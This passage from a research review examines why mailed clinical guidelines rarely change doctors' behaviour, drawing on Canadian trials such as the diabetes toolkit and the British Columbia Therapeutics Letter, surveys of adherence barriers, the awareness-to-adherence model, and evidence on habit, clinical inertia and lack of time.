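The Canadian Diabetes Association tried a more elaborate mailing. In December 2008 it published a new guideline of about 200 pages. It thought this was too long and complex for family doctors to absorb, so it made a brightly coloured box of materials about heart disease, the most common complication of diabetes. The box contained a covering letter, an eight-page summary, a four-page synopsis, a laminated card with a flowchart, and a pad of self-assessment sheets for patients.

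The association sent the box to most family doctors in Canada. In Ontario, half of 4,007 practices, chosen at random, got it in June 2009 and the rest in May 2010. *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care* (Shah, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2014) compared the two halves over the ten months in between. The practices looked after 933,789 people with diabetes. This is the trial that dominated the 2015 review's average for patients' health.

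In both groups, 2.5% of patients died or had a non-fatal heart attack (odds ratio 1.00, 0.96 to 1.03). Ten months is a short time in which to prevent heart attacks, but it is long enough to start patients on a drug, and doctors in the toolkit group did not do so more often. Among patients aged 65 and over who were not yet taking a statin, 12.4% started one in the toolkit group and 12.5% in the control group.

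Four results were significantly worse with the toolkit:

- 38.8% of patients had an electrocardiogram, against 40.2% in the control group.
- 7.8% had a cardiac stress test or heart scan, against 8.1%.
- 4.6% of older patients not already taking nitrates, a treatment for angina, started them, against 4.8%.
- 52.8% reached their blood-pressure target, against 63.5%, in a separate review of 1,592 patients' charts.

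Shah and colleagues say these findings may be due to chance. They also suggest that a box from a diabetes association, arriving soon after a new diabetes guideline, may have shifted doctors' attention from heart disease to blood sugar.

Their own baseline figures make this unlikely for the two heart tests. In the ten months before the comparison began, 39.5% of the toolkit group and 40.8% of the control group had an electrocardiogram, a gap of 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 afterwards. For stress tests and scans, the gap was 0.4 points before and 0.3 after. A trial this large could start out uneven because its patients were clustered in practices. With 233 patients per practice and a within-practice correlation of 0.053 for electrocardiograms, the effective sample size was 933,789 divided by about 13, or some 70,000. For deaths and heart attacks, which depend less on a practice's habits, the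 correlation was 0.003 and the effective sample size was about 550,000.

The blood-pressure difference is too large to dismiss in this way, but it comes from only 80 of the 767 practices the researchers approached, and they don't report how well blood pressure was controlled before the trial. They also tested about 30 outcomes, so one or two would be expected to come out significant by chance. Although the trial is good evidence that the toolkit did not help, it only weakly suggests that the toolkit did harm.

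Parsons, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Practice Doesn't Always Make Perfect*, interviewed 13 family doctors to learn why the toolkit failed, and analysed written comments from the doctors whose charts the researchers had reviewed. Most interviewees could not remember the box. Most said they did not open their own post, and much of what reached them went into the recycling. When they looked through the contents, they liked the laminated card, but most called the patient sheets wasted paper. The other contents seemed familiar, and one doctor had put the box away because "I already know the numbers".

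The interviews took place between one and two and a half years after the mailings, so a doctor who had forgotten the box may still have opened it. The researchers also found some of the participants through their own contacts. The written comments are more revealing, because the researchers could compare them with the charts. Before seeing their results, doctors were confident that they knew the guideline and were treating their patients well. Afterwards many were surprised. One found that 85% of the patients in the sample took statins but only 45% had reached the target. The same doctor had expected blood pressure to be the weakest area, but it scored 100%.

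Doctors mostly blamed the shortfall on patients who would not take their medicine or change their diet. Parsons and colleagues question this explanation. They think doctors already knew the guideline that the toolkit repeated, but did not know how well they themselves were performing. Many doctors said that the chart review had made them want to change, but their comments don't show whether they did.

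### The letters that worked

The Therapeutics Initiative, a group at the University of British Columbia, has published its *Therapeutics Letter* since 1994. Each issue is a short bulletin on drug treatment, and *Redesigning printed educational materials for primary care physicians* notes that the layout has stayed consistent. Between 1994 and 1997 the group tested its letters on 499 doctors in 24 local areas. It paired the areas by number of doctors, then randomly assigned one area in each pair to receive each letter on publication and the other to receive it three to eight months later. There were 258 doctors in the early group and 241 in the late group.

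The researchers used 12 of the first 20 letters, leaving out those without a clear message they could test against prescription records. For each letter, they picked one drug and predicted whether its use would rise or fall. In the three months before and the three months after the letter, they counted only new patients, meaning people who had received no drug of that class for at least a year.

The researchers measured the letter's effect as a ratio of ratios. Suppose the number of new patients on a recommended drug rises from 100 to 156 among doctors who have the letter, and from 100 to 120 among those still waiting for it. The numbers have grown by factors of 1.56 and 1.20, and dividing the first factor by the second gives 1.30. Where the researchers had predicted a fall, they swapped the periods before and after, so that a larger fall among doctors with the letter also gave a ratio above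 1.

Across all 12 letters, the relative risk was 1.30 (confidence interval 1.13 to 1.52). No single letter had a significant effect, but prescribing moved in the predicted direction for 11 of the 12. The exception was a letter on finasteride, a drug for an enlarged prostate. Some small trials look positive only because their analysis ignores clustering. The researchers avoided this by recalculating the result for all 4,096 ways the 12 pairs could have been assigned, and found that an effect as strong as theirs would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

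### Why the two provinces disagree

Part of the contrast arises because the British Columbia result is relative and the Ontario results are in percentage points, but some conflict remains when both are put in relative terms. The largest gain in the thiazide trial's widest interval is 3.5 points on 27.6%, a relative rise of 13%, which only just reaches the bottom of the British Columbia interval.

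The letters also asked for something easy. A doctor who is about to prescribe a drug anyway only has to choose a different one from the same class, and a new patient has no settled treatment to disturb. Referring someone for an eye examination is an extra task, and adding a drug to an existing treatment takes more persuasion. This may well explain why the letters did better than the eye-screening and diabetes messages. It cannot explain the thiazide trial, which also tested the choice of a first drug for new patients and found nothing. (The British Columbia group had earlier analysed its two letters on high blood pressure separately, and found no significant change there either.)

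The group stressed that its letters were a continuing series from a trusted source, but *informed* was also a regular publication, and 89% of the Ontario doctors who remembered receiving it found it useful. The effect cannot have built up over the 12 letters, because the control doctors received every letter a few months later and so had received nearly as many. The trial measured the average effect of one more letter from a familiar source. A more relevant difference may be that the letter was the whole mailing, whereas the Ontario article was two pages of a longer newsletter. But the Ontario card was on the front page, and it did no better.

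Timing is a more promising explanation. The British Columbia group counted prescriptions in the first three months after a letter (two months for the pair on blood pressure), while the Ontario researchers followed prescribing for a year. In the eye trial, the Ontario researchers started counting only three months after the mailing. If the thiazide card had raised prescribing by 30%, from 27.6% to about 36%, for three months and then stopped working, the average gain over the whole year would have been about 2 points, well within the trial's interval. Both sets of results could therefore be right if letters have a real effect that soon fades. Nobody has shown that this happened. The British Columbia trial could not follow the effect for longer because the control doctors began to receive the letters after three months.

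Another difference was that every copy of the *Therapeutics Letter* told doctors that the group would evaluate its effect on prescribing, and offered to leave out anyone who objected. No one did. The Ontario doctors did not know that their prescribing was being measured. Doctors may take more care over a drug when they expect someone to examine their prescriptions of it, so some of the 30% may be due to this and not to the advice. A later Canadian trial, which the NHS summarises in *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians*, suggests that being measured does affect prescribing. Among 3,465 doctors who prescribed the most antibiotics, a single posted letter comparing a doctor's prescribing with that of colleagues cut antibiotic prescriptions by 5%.

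## What do doctors say stops them from following guidelines?

The mailing trials showed that most doctors carried on as before, but seldom showed why. Researchers have asked doctors for their reasons in hundreds of surveys. Doctors most often blame lack of time, their patients, and guidelines that don't fit the individual patient. Many also don't know the guideline. But their answers are a poor guide to causes, because the obstacle they name most often can have almost no connection with whether they follow a recommendation. Researchers also count some departures from guidelines as failures even though they are good medical care.

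### Seven kinds of barrier

The standard list of reasons comes from Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999), in *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* They screened 5,658 titles published between 1966 and January 1998 and kept 76 articles, which contained 120 surveys of doctors and five studies based on interviews or focus groups. The surveys included 293 questions about possible barriers. They defined a barrier as anything changeable that limits complete adherence, so they left out a doctor's age, sex and specialty. They sorted the barriers into seven kinds, on the theory that a guideline has to affect what doctors know, then their attitudes, and then what they do.

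Two kinds of barrier concern knowledge. A doctor lacks awareness if she does not know that the guideline exists, and lacks familiarity if she has heard of it but does not know what it recommends. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation*, the plan for a Dutch trial, describes a typical case of unfamiliarity. A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, who develops diabetes and turns 75 may need to change from aspirin to a stronger anti-clotting drug, and a doctor can easily miss this in a ten-minute visit. Dutch family doctors have about 100 guidelines to remember, a tenth of which change every year.

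Four kinds concern attitudes:

- **Lack of agreement.** The doctor thinks the recommendation is wrong, or wrong for her patients. In one survey, 91% of respondents disagreed with the American Academy of Pediatrics about ribavirin, an antiviral drug for children with severe lung infections.
- **Lack of self-efficacy.** She doubts that she can do what the guideline recommends. Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues (2011), in *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, found that half of the Dutch family doctors they asked did not feel able to treat an overactive thyroid themselves with a combination of drugs.
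- **Lack of outcome expectancy.** She can do it but doubts that it will help. Advice from a doctor may raise the share of smokers who quit from 3% to 5%, which is a large benefit across a country. But a doctor who advises 100 smokers will see 95 of them carry on, and she can't tell which of the other five would have stopped anyway.
- **Inertia of previous practice.** She keeps to a habit, or lacks the motivation to change it. A paediatrician who has always told parents to lay babies on their fronts may go on saying so after the advice has changed.

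The seventh kind, external barriers, covers anything that stops a doctor who knows the guideline, accepts it and wants to follow it. A hospital may find it hard to cut its rate of planned caesareans if it has no anaesthetist at night. Patients can be a barrier too. Dutch guidelines advise waiting before giving antibiotics for a mild eye infection, and 76% of the doctors Lugtenberg and colleagues questioned said this was hard to reconcile with what patients wanted.

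| Barrier | Surveys | Share of doctors reporting it, lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | 46 | 1% to 84% | Unclear |
| Lack of familiarity | 31 | 0% to 89% | 56.5% |
| Lack of agreement with a specific guideline | 33 | 1% to 91% | Not given |
| Lack of agreement with guidelines in general | 15 | 7% to 85% | Not given |
| Lack of self-efficacy | 19 | 1% to 65% | 13% |
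| Lack of outcome expectancy | 8 | 8% to 90% | 26% |
| Inertia of previous practice | 14 | 23% to 66% | 42% |
| External barriers | 34 | Not given | Not given |

(The median for awareness is unclear because Cabana and colleagues print 54.5% both for the share of doctors who were unaware and for the response rate of the same surveys, which looks like a slip.)

The percentages in the last column are a poor basis for ranking the barriers from ignorance down to self-doubt, because researchers asked about only one type of barrier in 70 of the 120 surveys (58%), and never about more than five. Researchers who asked only whether doctors had heard of a guideline could find no barrier except ignorance. The 56.5% and the 13% therefore come mostly from different doctors answering questions about different guidelines. Three-quarters of the surveys on outcome expectancy concerned preventive advice such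 as counselling, so that median may not apply to prescribing.

Cabana and colleagues' scoring also pushes up the figure for unfamiliarity, because where doctors had answered several test questions about a guideline, the team used the question that most of them got wrong. Only three of the 74 surveys that measured awareness or familiarity measured both, and in all three, more doctors lacked familiarity than awareness.

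Doctors also object more readily to guidelines in general than to any particular guideline. When researchers asked about guidelines in general, at least 10% of doctors endorsed the objection in 41 of 43 cases, compared with 29 of 47 when they asked about specific guidelines. A survey about guidelines in general is therefore likely to overstate how much doctors will resist a given recommendation.

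Almost all of the surveys used closed questions, so doctors could choose only from reasons that researchers had thought of. Cabana and colleagues mention several that nobody had asked about, including visits from drug company representatives and the fear of standing out. *Factors affecting general practitioners' decisions about plain radiography for back pain*, a later qualitative study, added that some doctors may order an X-ray because refusing one would provoke difficult feelings, or because other parts of the health system expect it. The revised list now counts ignorance as a barrier only if the doctor does not already practise as the guideline recommends.

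### How small losses multiply

Pathman, Konrad and colleagues (1996), in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance*, proposed that a doctor must first become aware of a guideline, then agree with it, then decide to adopt it, and finally adhere to it by following it regularly when it applies. They tested this by sending questionnaires to 3,014 family doctors and paediatricians in nine American states, and about two-thirds of them replied. The questions were about two recommendations, to give all infants hepatitis B vaccine and to use a newer, acellular whooping cough vaccine for a child's fourth and fifth doses.

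| Stage | Hepatitis B | Whooping cough |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Agreed | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Adopted | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Adhered | 30.1% | 35.2% |

These figures are shares of doctors, not of eligible cases. Almost all doctors had heard of the hepatitis B recommendation, so another announcement could have informed at most 1.6% of them. The largest drop came at the last step, from the 78% who had decided to give the vaccine to the 30% who regularly gave it. For whooping cough, the drops were more even, and the largest came between hearing of the recommendation and agreeing with it.

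An invented example shows what such losses do together. Suppose that 90% of doctors know of a guideline, 85% of those agree with it, 70% of those who agree adopt it, and the adopters follow it in 80% of eligible cases. No step looks like a disaster, but if all doctors see the same number of patients and nobody outside the chain follows the recommendation, adherence is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.43

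or 43%. Now suppose a mailing works perfectly and informs every doctor who had not heard of the guideline. If the later steps stay the same, adherence rises to 48%, a gain of about 5 points. This is close to the 4 points that Cochrane found for printed materials. The numbers are invented, so the match proves nothing, but a mailing could evidently do everything its sender hoped for as a source of information and still barely change care. If every doctor who agreed also adopted the guideline, adherence would reach 61%.

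Not all doctors move through the stages in order. In the hepatitis B survey, 11% had adopted the recommendation without agreeing with it, which is why adoption exceeds agreement in the table. Otherwise the answers fit the model well. For each vaccine, about nine in ten doctors had reached every stage before the furthest one they reached. This supports the model less than it seems to, because each doctor answered only once, and a single answer doesn't show the order in which a doctor reached the stages. A doctor who copied her colleagues, then read the guideline and found that she agreed with it, would fit the model equally well.

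Pathman and colleagues also found that a given characteristic of a doctor or practice usually predicted movement at only one or two steps. *Adopting Immunization Recommendations* (Freed, Pathman and colleagues, 1998) later grouped the influences into those from the practice where a doctor works and those from the information she receives. Better information may therefore help a doctor agree with a guideline but not help her once she has adopted it and keeps forgetting to follow it.

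The pattern holds beyond vaccines. Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, found 11 studies that had followed 29 recommendations through these stages. Doctors dropped out at every stage, and median adherence was 34%. The largest drop came between adoption and adherence for drug recommendations, as with hepatitis B, and between awareness and agreement for recommendations on managing a condition. An Australian surgeon interviewed for *User perceptions of surgical antimicrobial prophylaxis guidelines in orthopaedic surgery* said, "So, we're aware of them, but we don't necessarily use them."

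Some guidelines are used more widely. In *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden*, 76% of respondents reported regularly using a guideline that had reached them only by passive dissemination. This figure is self-reported, and the lack of a validated Scandinavian alternative may have increased use.

### Has the ranking changed since 1999?

Reviewers since Cabana have mostly ranked barriers by how often studies mention them. Ciro Correa, Lugo-Agudelo and colleagues (2020), in *Individual, health system, and contextual barriers and facilitators for the implementation*, combined 25 reviews that covered 960 studies. Lack of time and ignorance of the guideline or the evidence behind it each appear in 14 of the 25 reviews. Lack of confidence and lack of equipment or other resources each appear in 12. They also emphasize the lack of a leader to take charge of putting the guideline into use,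 though only five reviews mention it.

External barriers are more clearly the most common in some regional reviews. In *Barriers to and Facilitators of Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a 2020 review of research from the Middle East and North Africa, the most common barriers were shortages of time, resources, training and the recommended tests or treatments. In *Barriers and facilitators of adherence to clinical practice guidelines in Germany*, Shehu, Kugler and colleagues (2024) sorted 138 barriers from 24 studies. The largest group, with 39 barriers, concerned the working environment, followed by features of the guidelines with 24 and doctors' beliefs about consequences with 23, while only 10 concerned knowledge.

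The German gap arises partly from counting labels instead of studies. Lack of time, reported in ten of the studies, counts as one barrier, and so does the lack of a pharmacy for continuous care, reported in only one. Counted by study, 17 reported barriers related to the working environment and 14 reported barriers related to knowledge, which is hardly a difference.

Other recent reviews have barely changed the list. *Determinants of clinical practice guidelines' utilization for the management of musculoskeletal disorders* (2021) found much the same barriers as Cabana and colleagues. It also suggested one that the literature had neglected, that guidelines often contradict one another. Reviewers may be losing interest in the question. Of the 13 reviews in the 2026 umbrella review *Implementation of healthcare guidelines in public health*, five examined what helps or hinders adherence, and nine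 examined ways to improve the use of guidelines.

Two Dutch surveys give a better comparison, because the researchers asked the same doctors about every type of barrier for the same recommendation. Lugtenberg and colleagues asked 264 family doctors about 16 recommendations. On average, 9% said they did not know the recommendation well, 30% pointed to patients' abilities or behaviour, and 25% thought the advice did not suit individual patients. *Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline* (Ragamin, van Halewijn and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 213 family doctors about five recommendations for eczema. On average, 11% said they did not know the recommendation, 27% cited lack of time and 66% cited patients' behaviour.

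Ignorance looks much less common here than in Cabana's medians of over 50%. But almost all Dutch family doctors belong to the college that writes these guidelines, so they have unusually good reason to know them. They also rated their own knowledge, whereas some of the doctors in the older surveys had to answer test questions. The method makes a difference even within the Netherlands. *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?* (Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues, 2009) reports that when 30 family doctors discussed 56 recommendations in focus groups, lack of knowledge was among the three most prominent barriers.

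In most recent surveys, doctors cite external barriers most often, especially lack of time, while lack of knowledge is as common or nearly so. This probably doesn't reflect a change in medicine, because the older surveys didn't support a ranking and the later ones asked different questions. Barriers also vary widely between recommendations. On average, 13% of the Dutch doctors cited lack of time, but 53% did so for the recommendation to give long-term information and support to stroke patients and their carers.

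### Are the answers reliable?

The eczema survey shows that many doctors can report a barrier that stops few of them from following a guideline. One recommendation was to advise patients to use moisturising creams even when their skin is calm. Although 81% of doctors said that patients' behaviour was a barrier to this, 98% said that they followed the recommendation.

Ragamin and colleagues then checked how strongly each barrier correlated with adherence, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across the five recommendations, the correlation for patients' behaviour was close to zero, at −0.07. Only 6.6% of doctors cited disagreement with the content of the recommendation, but this barrier had the strongest correlation, at −0.62. They suggest that doctors may unconsciously blame things they can't control, as the Ontario doctors seem to have done when they explained their disappointing charts in the toolkit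 trial.

Patients and time may still matter, because a correlation picks up differences between doctors and would miss an obstacle that holds all of them back equally. If every doctor had ten minutes per patient, lack of time could not explain why some followed a guideline and others didn't, but twenty minutes might still help them all. The strong correlation for disagreement is also open to doubt. Doctors reported their opinions and their adherence in the same questionnaire, and someone who has just ticked "I disagree" is unlikely to then tick "I follow this".

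A better test is to compare what doctors say about barriers with their patients' charts. *Predicting Physician Guideline Compliance* (Maue et al., 2004) did this at five sites in Florida that were introducing guidelines for conditions such as asthma and indigestion. The researchers asked clinicians about barriers at the start, and four months later asked how often they had followed the guideline. Clinicians who saw more barriers reported lower adherence, with a correlation of −0.47. When the researchers measured adherence from the charts instead, the correlation was −0.11. Clinicians also estimated their own adherence at 65% on average, compared with 54% in the charts.

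Answers about barriers seem to predict other answers but not behaviour, though the study was too small to settle this. Its chart comparison covered only 42 clinicians, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.2. Other researchers have found similar mismatches. In *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals' response*, all 49 survey respondents said that they assessed risk and protective factors when they suspected child abuse, but the researchers found almost no such assessments in the records. The staff may have done the assessments without recording them, or they may have given the answer that sounded right. German family doctors in *Acceptance and perceived barriers of implementing a guideline for managing low back pain* said that they had already been treating patients as the guideline recommended, but also that the guideline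 had changed how they treated them.

Doctors who answer surveys about guidelines probably like guidelines more than doctors who don't. Only 38% of the doctors Lugtenberg and colleagues approached completed the questionnaire, and on average 77% of those said they followed a given recommendation. If half of the doctors who didn't respond followed it, the figure for all the doctors approached would be about 60%. Shehu and colleagues judged the risk of this kind of bias to be high in every German survey they reviewed.

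Surveys are still useful for finding out what might stop doctors from following a particular recommendation, such as a skill they lack or a test they can't order. But they can't show how much removing that barrier would improve adherence. To measure that, researchers have to remove the barrier for some doctors and compare them with others, as they have in trials of measures tailored to local obstacles.

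### When the doctor is right

Doctors sometimes have good reason to disagree with a guideline or depart from it, although the discussion so far has treated every departure as a failure and disagreement as an obstacle to overcome. Aspirin is standard treatment for a heart attack, but a doctor should not give it to a patient who is allergic to it. A patient may also refuse a treatment, arrive too late for it, or have other illnesses that make it unsuitable.

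Doctors may also know something that the guideline's writers did not. *Prevalence and correlates of paediatric guideline non-adherence for initial empirical care* examined children's hospital care in six low- and middle-income settings. It applied the guidelines strictly, recording non-adherence even when a doctor chose an antibiotic because of local resistance that the guideline did not cover. Doctors at the Pakistani site said they deliberately avoided the first-choice antibiotics because so many of the local bacteria resisted them, so pressing them to follow the guideline more closely could have harmed children.

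Doctors' scepticism about guidelines is sometimes reasonable too. Scott and Guyatt, in *Suggestions for improving guideline utility and trustworthiness*, cite an assessment of 130 guidelines that American specialist societies produced between 2006 and 2011. Only a third met more than half of the Institute of Medicine's standards, which cover areas such as conflicts of interest and the handling of evidence. This is a harsh test, because most of the guidelines were older than the standards.

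Researchers can't tell from a prescription record whether a doctor ignored a guideline or read it and rightly decided that it did not apply. *Beyond the threshold* makes this point about adoption research in general, and argues that a doctor who rightly decides a guideline does not apply has used it properly. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to examine departures case by case. The child abuse study came close to this by allowing for steps that staff had left out on purpose. With that correction, adherence was high whether or not staff had the computer tool, and higher than in earlier research that had not allowed for valid reasons. The correction may be too generous, however, because staff may have left out some steps deliberately but without a good reason.

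The remaining gap also looks worse when researchers count patients instead of individual points of care. *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines* checked 1,224 points of care for 501 patients of Austrian family doctors. Doctors had not followed the guideline on 16.8% of the points, but 36.9% of patients had at least one miss. These patients averaged almost two of the target diseases each, and when a patient has several diseases, the doctor has more recommendations to miss and more reasons to set one aside.

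The adherence target should be lower when more departures from the guideline are justified. In an invented example, doctors follow a guideline for 60 of 100 eligible patients, and independent reviewers judge that 15 of the 40 departures were right for the patient. The target should then be 85%, because following the guideline for all 100 patients would have meant mistreating 15 of them.

One way to account for this in a score is to remove the 15 justified cases from the calculation, which gives 60 out of 85, or 71%. Another is to count them as successes, since the doctor made the right decision, which gives 75%. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, from Japan, points out that the first method gives doctors no credit for recognising exceptions and leaves them with a lower score.

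Under Britain's payment scheme for family practices, doctors could themselves exempt patients who were unsuitable for a treatment or declined it. *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions* reports that a typical practice exempted about 8% of eligible patients from the yearly dementia review. The study included those patients in its main calculation because people who miss a review can still end up in hospital. This was reasonable, since a doctor who can excuse her own omissions can also excuse neglect. Case-by-case appeals, which *From exception to insight* describes in a national quality programme, are one way to have someone else check the reasons, but they cost far more per patient.

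A higher adherence score does not guarantee healthier patients either. *Guideline adherence and health outcomes in diabetes mellitus type 2 patients* found large differences in adherence between practices, but no link between adherence and patients' health after adjusting for the kinds of patients each practice treated. The study looked at only a single point in time, and 15 of the 33 groups of practices invited refused to take part, so this is weak evidence that adherence makes no difference, but it is a reason not to value the last few points of adherence for their own sake.

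Publication also looks slightly more effective when justified departures are excluded. In the invented example, a mailing that raises adherence by 4 points closes 10% of the apparent 40-point gap, but 16% of the 25 points worth closing.

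## Why do doctors who know and accept a guideline still not follow it?

In June 1986, a consensus conference in Canada called for fewer caesarean sections. Its statement, which professional organisations endorsed, advised obstetricians on managing labour in women who had already had a caesarean and women whose baby was lying bottom first. Lomas and other researchers surveyed hospitals and obstetricians in Ontario before and after the statement's release and compared the answers with hospital discharge records.

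In the discharge records, the upward trend in caesarean rates barely changed after the guideline came out, although 87% to 94% of the obstetricians surveyed knew of it and 82.5% to 85% agreed with it. A third said they had changed their practice because of it. Obstetricians reported that the share of women with a previous caesarean who had another one had fallen from 72.2% to 61.1%, but caesarean rates in the discharge records were 15% to 49% higher than obstetricians had reported.

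A researcher with only the survey would have credited the guideline with an 11-point gain, almost three times Cochrane's median for printed materials. If the true rate of repeat caesareans was even 15% above the reported 61.1%, it was about 70%, only about 2 points below where obstetricians said they had started. They may have underestimated the earlier rate as well, so the real fall could have been larger. A companion paper, *Obstetrical attitudes and practices before and after the Canadian consensus conference statement* (Pierre, Vayda and colleagues, 1991), found only a small decline in repeat caesareans in the hospital statistics. The obstetricians need not have been dishonest, since few doctors keep a running count of their own operations, and someone who has recently accepted a policy may well remember the cases that fit it.

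Lack of information explains only a little of this. Obstetricians answered only 67% of questions about the recommendations correctly, and Pierre and colleagues found that they tended to remember the advice as more cautious than it was, so some who agreed with the guideline were agreeing with a milder version of it. However, the obstetricians' attitudes had matched the recommendations even before the release. When researchers described hypothetical patients, the obstetricians favoured letting them try labour, but they still operated on real patients.

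### Were the doctors short of motivation?

The theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, can help find what stops a doctor from following a guideline. In this theory, a doctor refers patients for eye screening if she intends to, and her intention depends on her attitude (whether she thinks referral is a good idea), perceived social pressure (whether she thinks colleagues and experts expect it) and perceived control (whether she thinks she can easily do it). Control also affects action directly, since a doctor who wants to refer a patient can't do so if no eye specialist is within reach.

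A mailing could plausibly improve a doctor's attitude or make her feel that others expect something of her, but it gives her little extra control. Grimshaw and colleagues therefore predicted that any effect of the Ontario eye-screening messages would come from strengthening doctors' intentions. To test this, they sent questionnaires to 1,512 of the doctors in the trial, 252 from each of its six groups, two months before the mailing and six months after it, and paid $20 for each one completed. In all, 473 doctors (31.3%) replied both times, and 437 of them answered everything the analysis needed.

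Before the mailing, doctors' intention to refer patients already averaged 6.29 on a scale from 1 to 7. Attitude averaged 6.18, social pressure 6.07 and control 6.04. None of the four improved significantly afterwards. Based on the confidence intervals, intention rose by at most 0.05 points from the article, 0.25 from the pad of patient reminders and 0.38 from the card. The messages were meant to persuade doctors, but the doctors were already persuaded, and still fewer than a third of patients in the trial had the examination.

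The doctors who replied may have been keener than the rest, as in other surveys. But if the others had weaker intentions, the mailing had more room to strengthen them, and the trial, which included both groups, still found no effect.

More than 80% of the doctors named something else that affected whether patients were screened. Some forgot to mention screening, were too busy, or disliked having to write a referral letter every year. Others blamed long waits or the distance to a specialist. Some patients saw no point in the examination, or believed that the province no longer paid for it, though it still did for people with diabetes. The mailing addressed some of these problems but could not shorten the wait for a specialist.

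Presseau, Grimshaw and colleagues (2016), in *A theory-based process evaluation alongside a randomised controlled trial*, repeated the survey with doctors in the thiazide trial and got much the same result. Among 426 doctors, the average intention was 5.9 before the mailing and did not change significantly, even among those who received the card that psychologists had based on this theory. Doctors said they had prescribed a thiazide to 6.6 of their last ten elderly patients with newly diagnosed, uncomplicated high blood pressure, but in the trial's records the figure was about 28%. The two figures are not entirely comparable, because the trial counted only patients who started on a thiazide and nothing else, and the survey attracted more doctors with university posts. Still, the gap is in the same direction as in the caesarean study, and larger.

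Clinicians' intentions predict their behaviour to some extent. *Healthcare professionals' intentions and behaviours* (Godin, Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues, 2008) reviewed studies that measured clinicians' beliefs first and their behaviour later. On average, theories that predict behaviour from such beliefs accounted for 31% of the variation in behaviour between clinicians. The figure was 44% in the four studies where clinicians reported their own behaviour, but only 13% in the eleven where researchers measured it in some other way.

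The 13% may be too low. Many of those eleven studies asked about an intention to do one thing and then measured something else. One asked nurses whether they intended to support women in labour, then recorded how long the labour lasted. Intention also can't explain much of the variation in behaviour when nearly all doctors score 6 or 7 on it. Still, if these figures are roughly right, even a mailing that strengthened intentions would have had only a modest effect on care.

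### Habit

A family doctor who has started patients on the same blood-pressure drug for fifteen years probably sees a high reading and writes the usual prescription without comparing the alternatives. Nilsen, Roback and colleagues (2012), in *Creatures of habit*, define habits as automatic responses to cues in a person's surroundings, learned by repeating a behaviour when those cues are present. They argue that theories based on intention explain how people start a new behaviour but not why they continue an old one. Studies of behaviour such as wearing seat belts and buying fast food have found that the stronger a person's habit is, the less their intention predicts what they will do. People with strong habits also tend to overlook information that might lead them to change.

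Habit makes it harder to unlearn a practice than to learn one. A doctor has to remember to use a new test, but to give up an old drug she has to notice when she is about to prescribe it automatically. The letters in British Columbia don't fit this theory well, because they did change which drug doctors chose, at least for three months.

The direct evidence comes from *The Relationship between Habit and Healthcare Professional Behaviour in Clinical Practice*, in which Potthoff, Rasul and colleagues combined nine British studies of 1,975 doctors and dentists. They found a correlation of 0.35 between the strength of a habit and how clinicians behaved, so habit accounts for about 12% of the variation in behaviour (0.35 squared). Unlike the results for intention, this result did not depend on whether researchers measured the behaviour objectively or relied on clinicians' own reports.

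The correlation doesn't show that habit causes the behaviour. Seven of the nine studies measured everything at one point in time, and most asked clinicians whether they "automatically" considered an action when they saw a patient. A dentist who takes an X-ray at every check-up will probably say yes, whatever first led her to do it. Nilsen and colleagues concede that no one has established how often failure to follow a guideline is habitual. For the eye referrals, "habit" may be the wrong word, since a patient who sees well gives the doctor no cue to think about the retina.

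If cues matter, changing them should change care. *Habit Formation to Enhance Implementation of Evidence-based Practice* (Patel-Syed, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which ten children's trauma centres built alcohol screening questions into the standard admission form, and nurses got badge holders with a slogan about screening. The share of patients screened rose from 25.2% to 47.7%. But the trial combined these cues with other measures, and a form with set questions can increase screening whether or not nurses develop a habit. To test whether they had, researchers would have to remove the questions from the form and see whether nurses kept asking them. Patel-Syed and colleagues say little is known about which cues work in busy clinics, or how long clinicians take to form a habit.

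### Clinical inertia

Clinical inertia is the failure to start or step up a treatment that the doctor knows is indicated. It differs from habit because the doctor thinks about the patient and decides to wait. Suppose a man who takes one drug for high blood pressure has a reading slightly above his target. He feels well, he slept badly last night, and a second drug might make him dizzy. Checking again in three months seems sensible.

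The doctor can usually give the same reasons at the next visit. If she puts off the decision at 70% of such visits, about half of these patients (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) will still be on one drug after two visits, and about a quarter after four. She could defend each delay, and would never feel that she had rejected the guideline.

Inertia may partly explain why more than half of the patients in the Ontario diabetes drug trial got neither a new drug nor a higher dose within a year. But prescription records don't show which doctors were being careful and which were putting off a change in treatment.

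### Lack of time

Doctors often say that they don't have time to follow guidelines, and for primary care as a whole the arithmetic supports them. *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (Porter, Boyd and colleagues) simulated a doctor with 2,500 patients representative of American adults, and found that guideline-recommended care would take 26.7 hours a day, according to HealthDay's *Not Enough Time in a Day for Recommended Primary Care* (2022). The paper also simulated a doctor who shares the work with nurses, counsellors and other staff, and UChicago Medicine's *Primary care doctors would need more than 24 hours/day* gives the breakdown for that case.

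| Hours a day | Doctor alone | Doctor in a team |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Chronic disease | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Acute illness | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Records and messages | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 9.3 |

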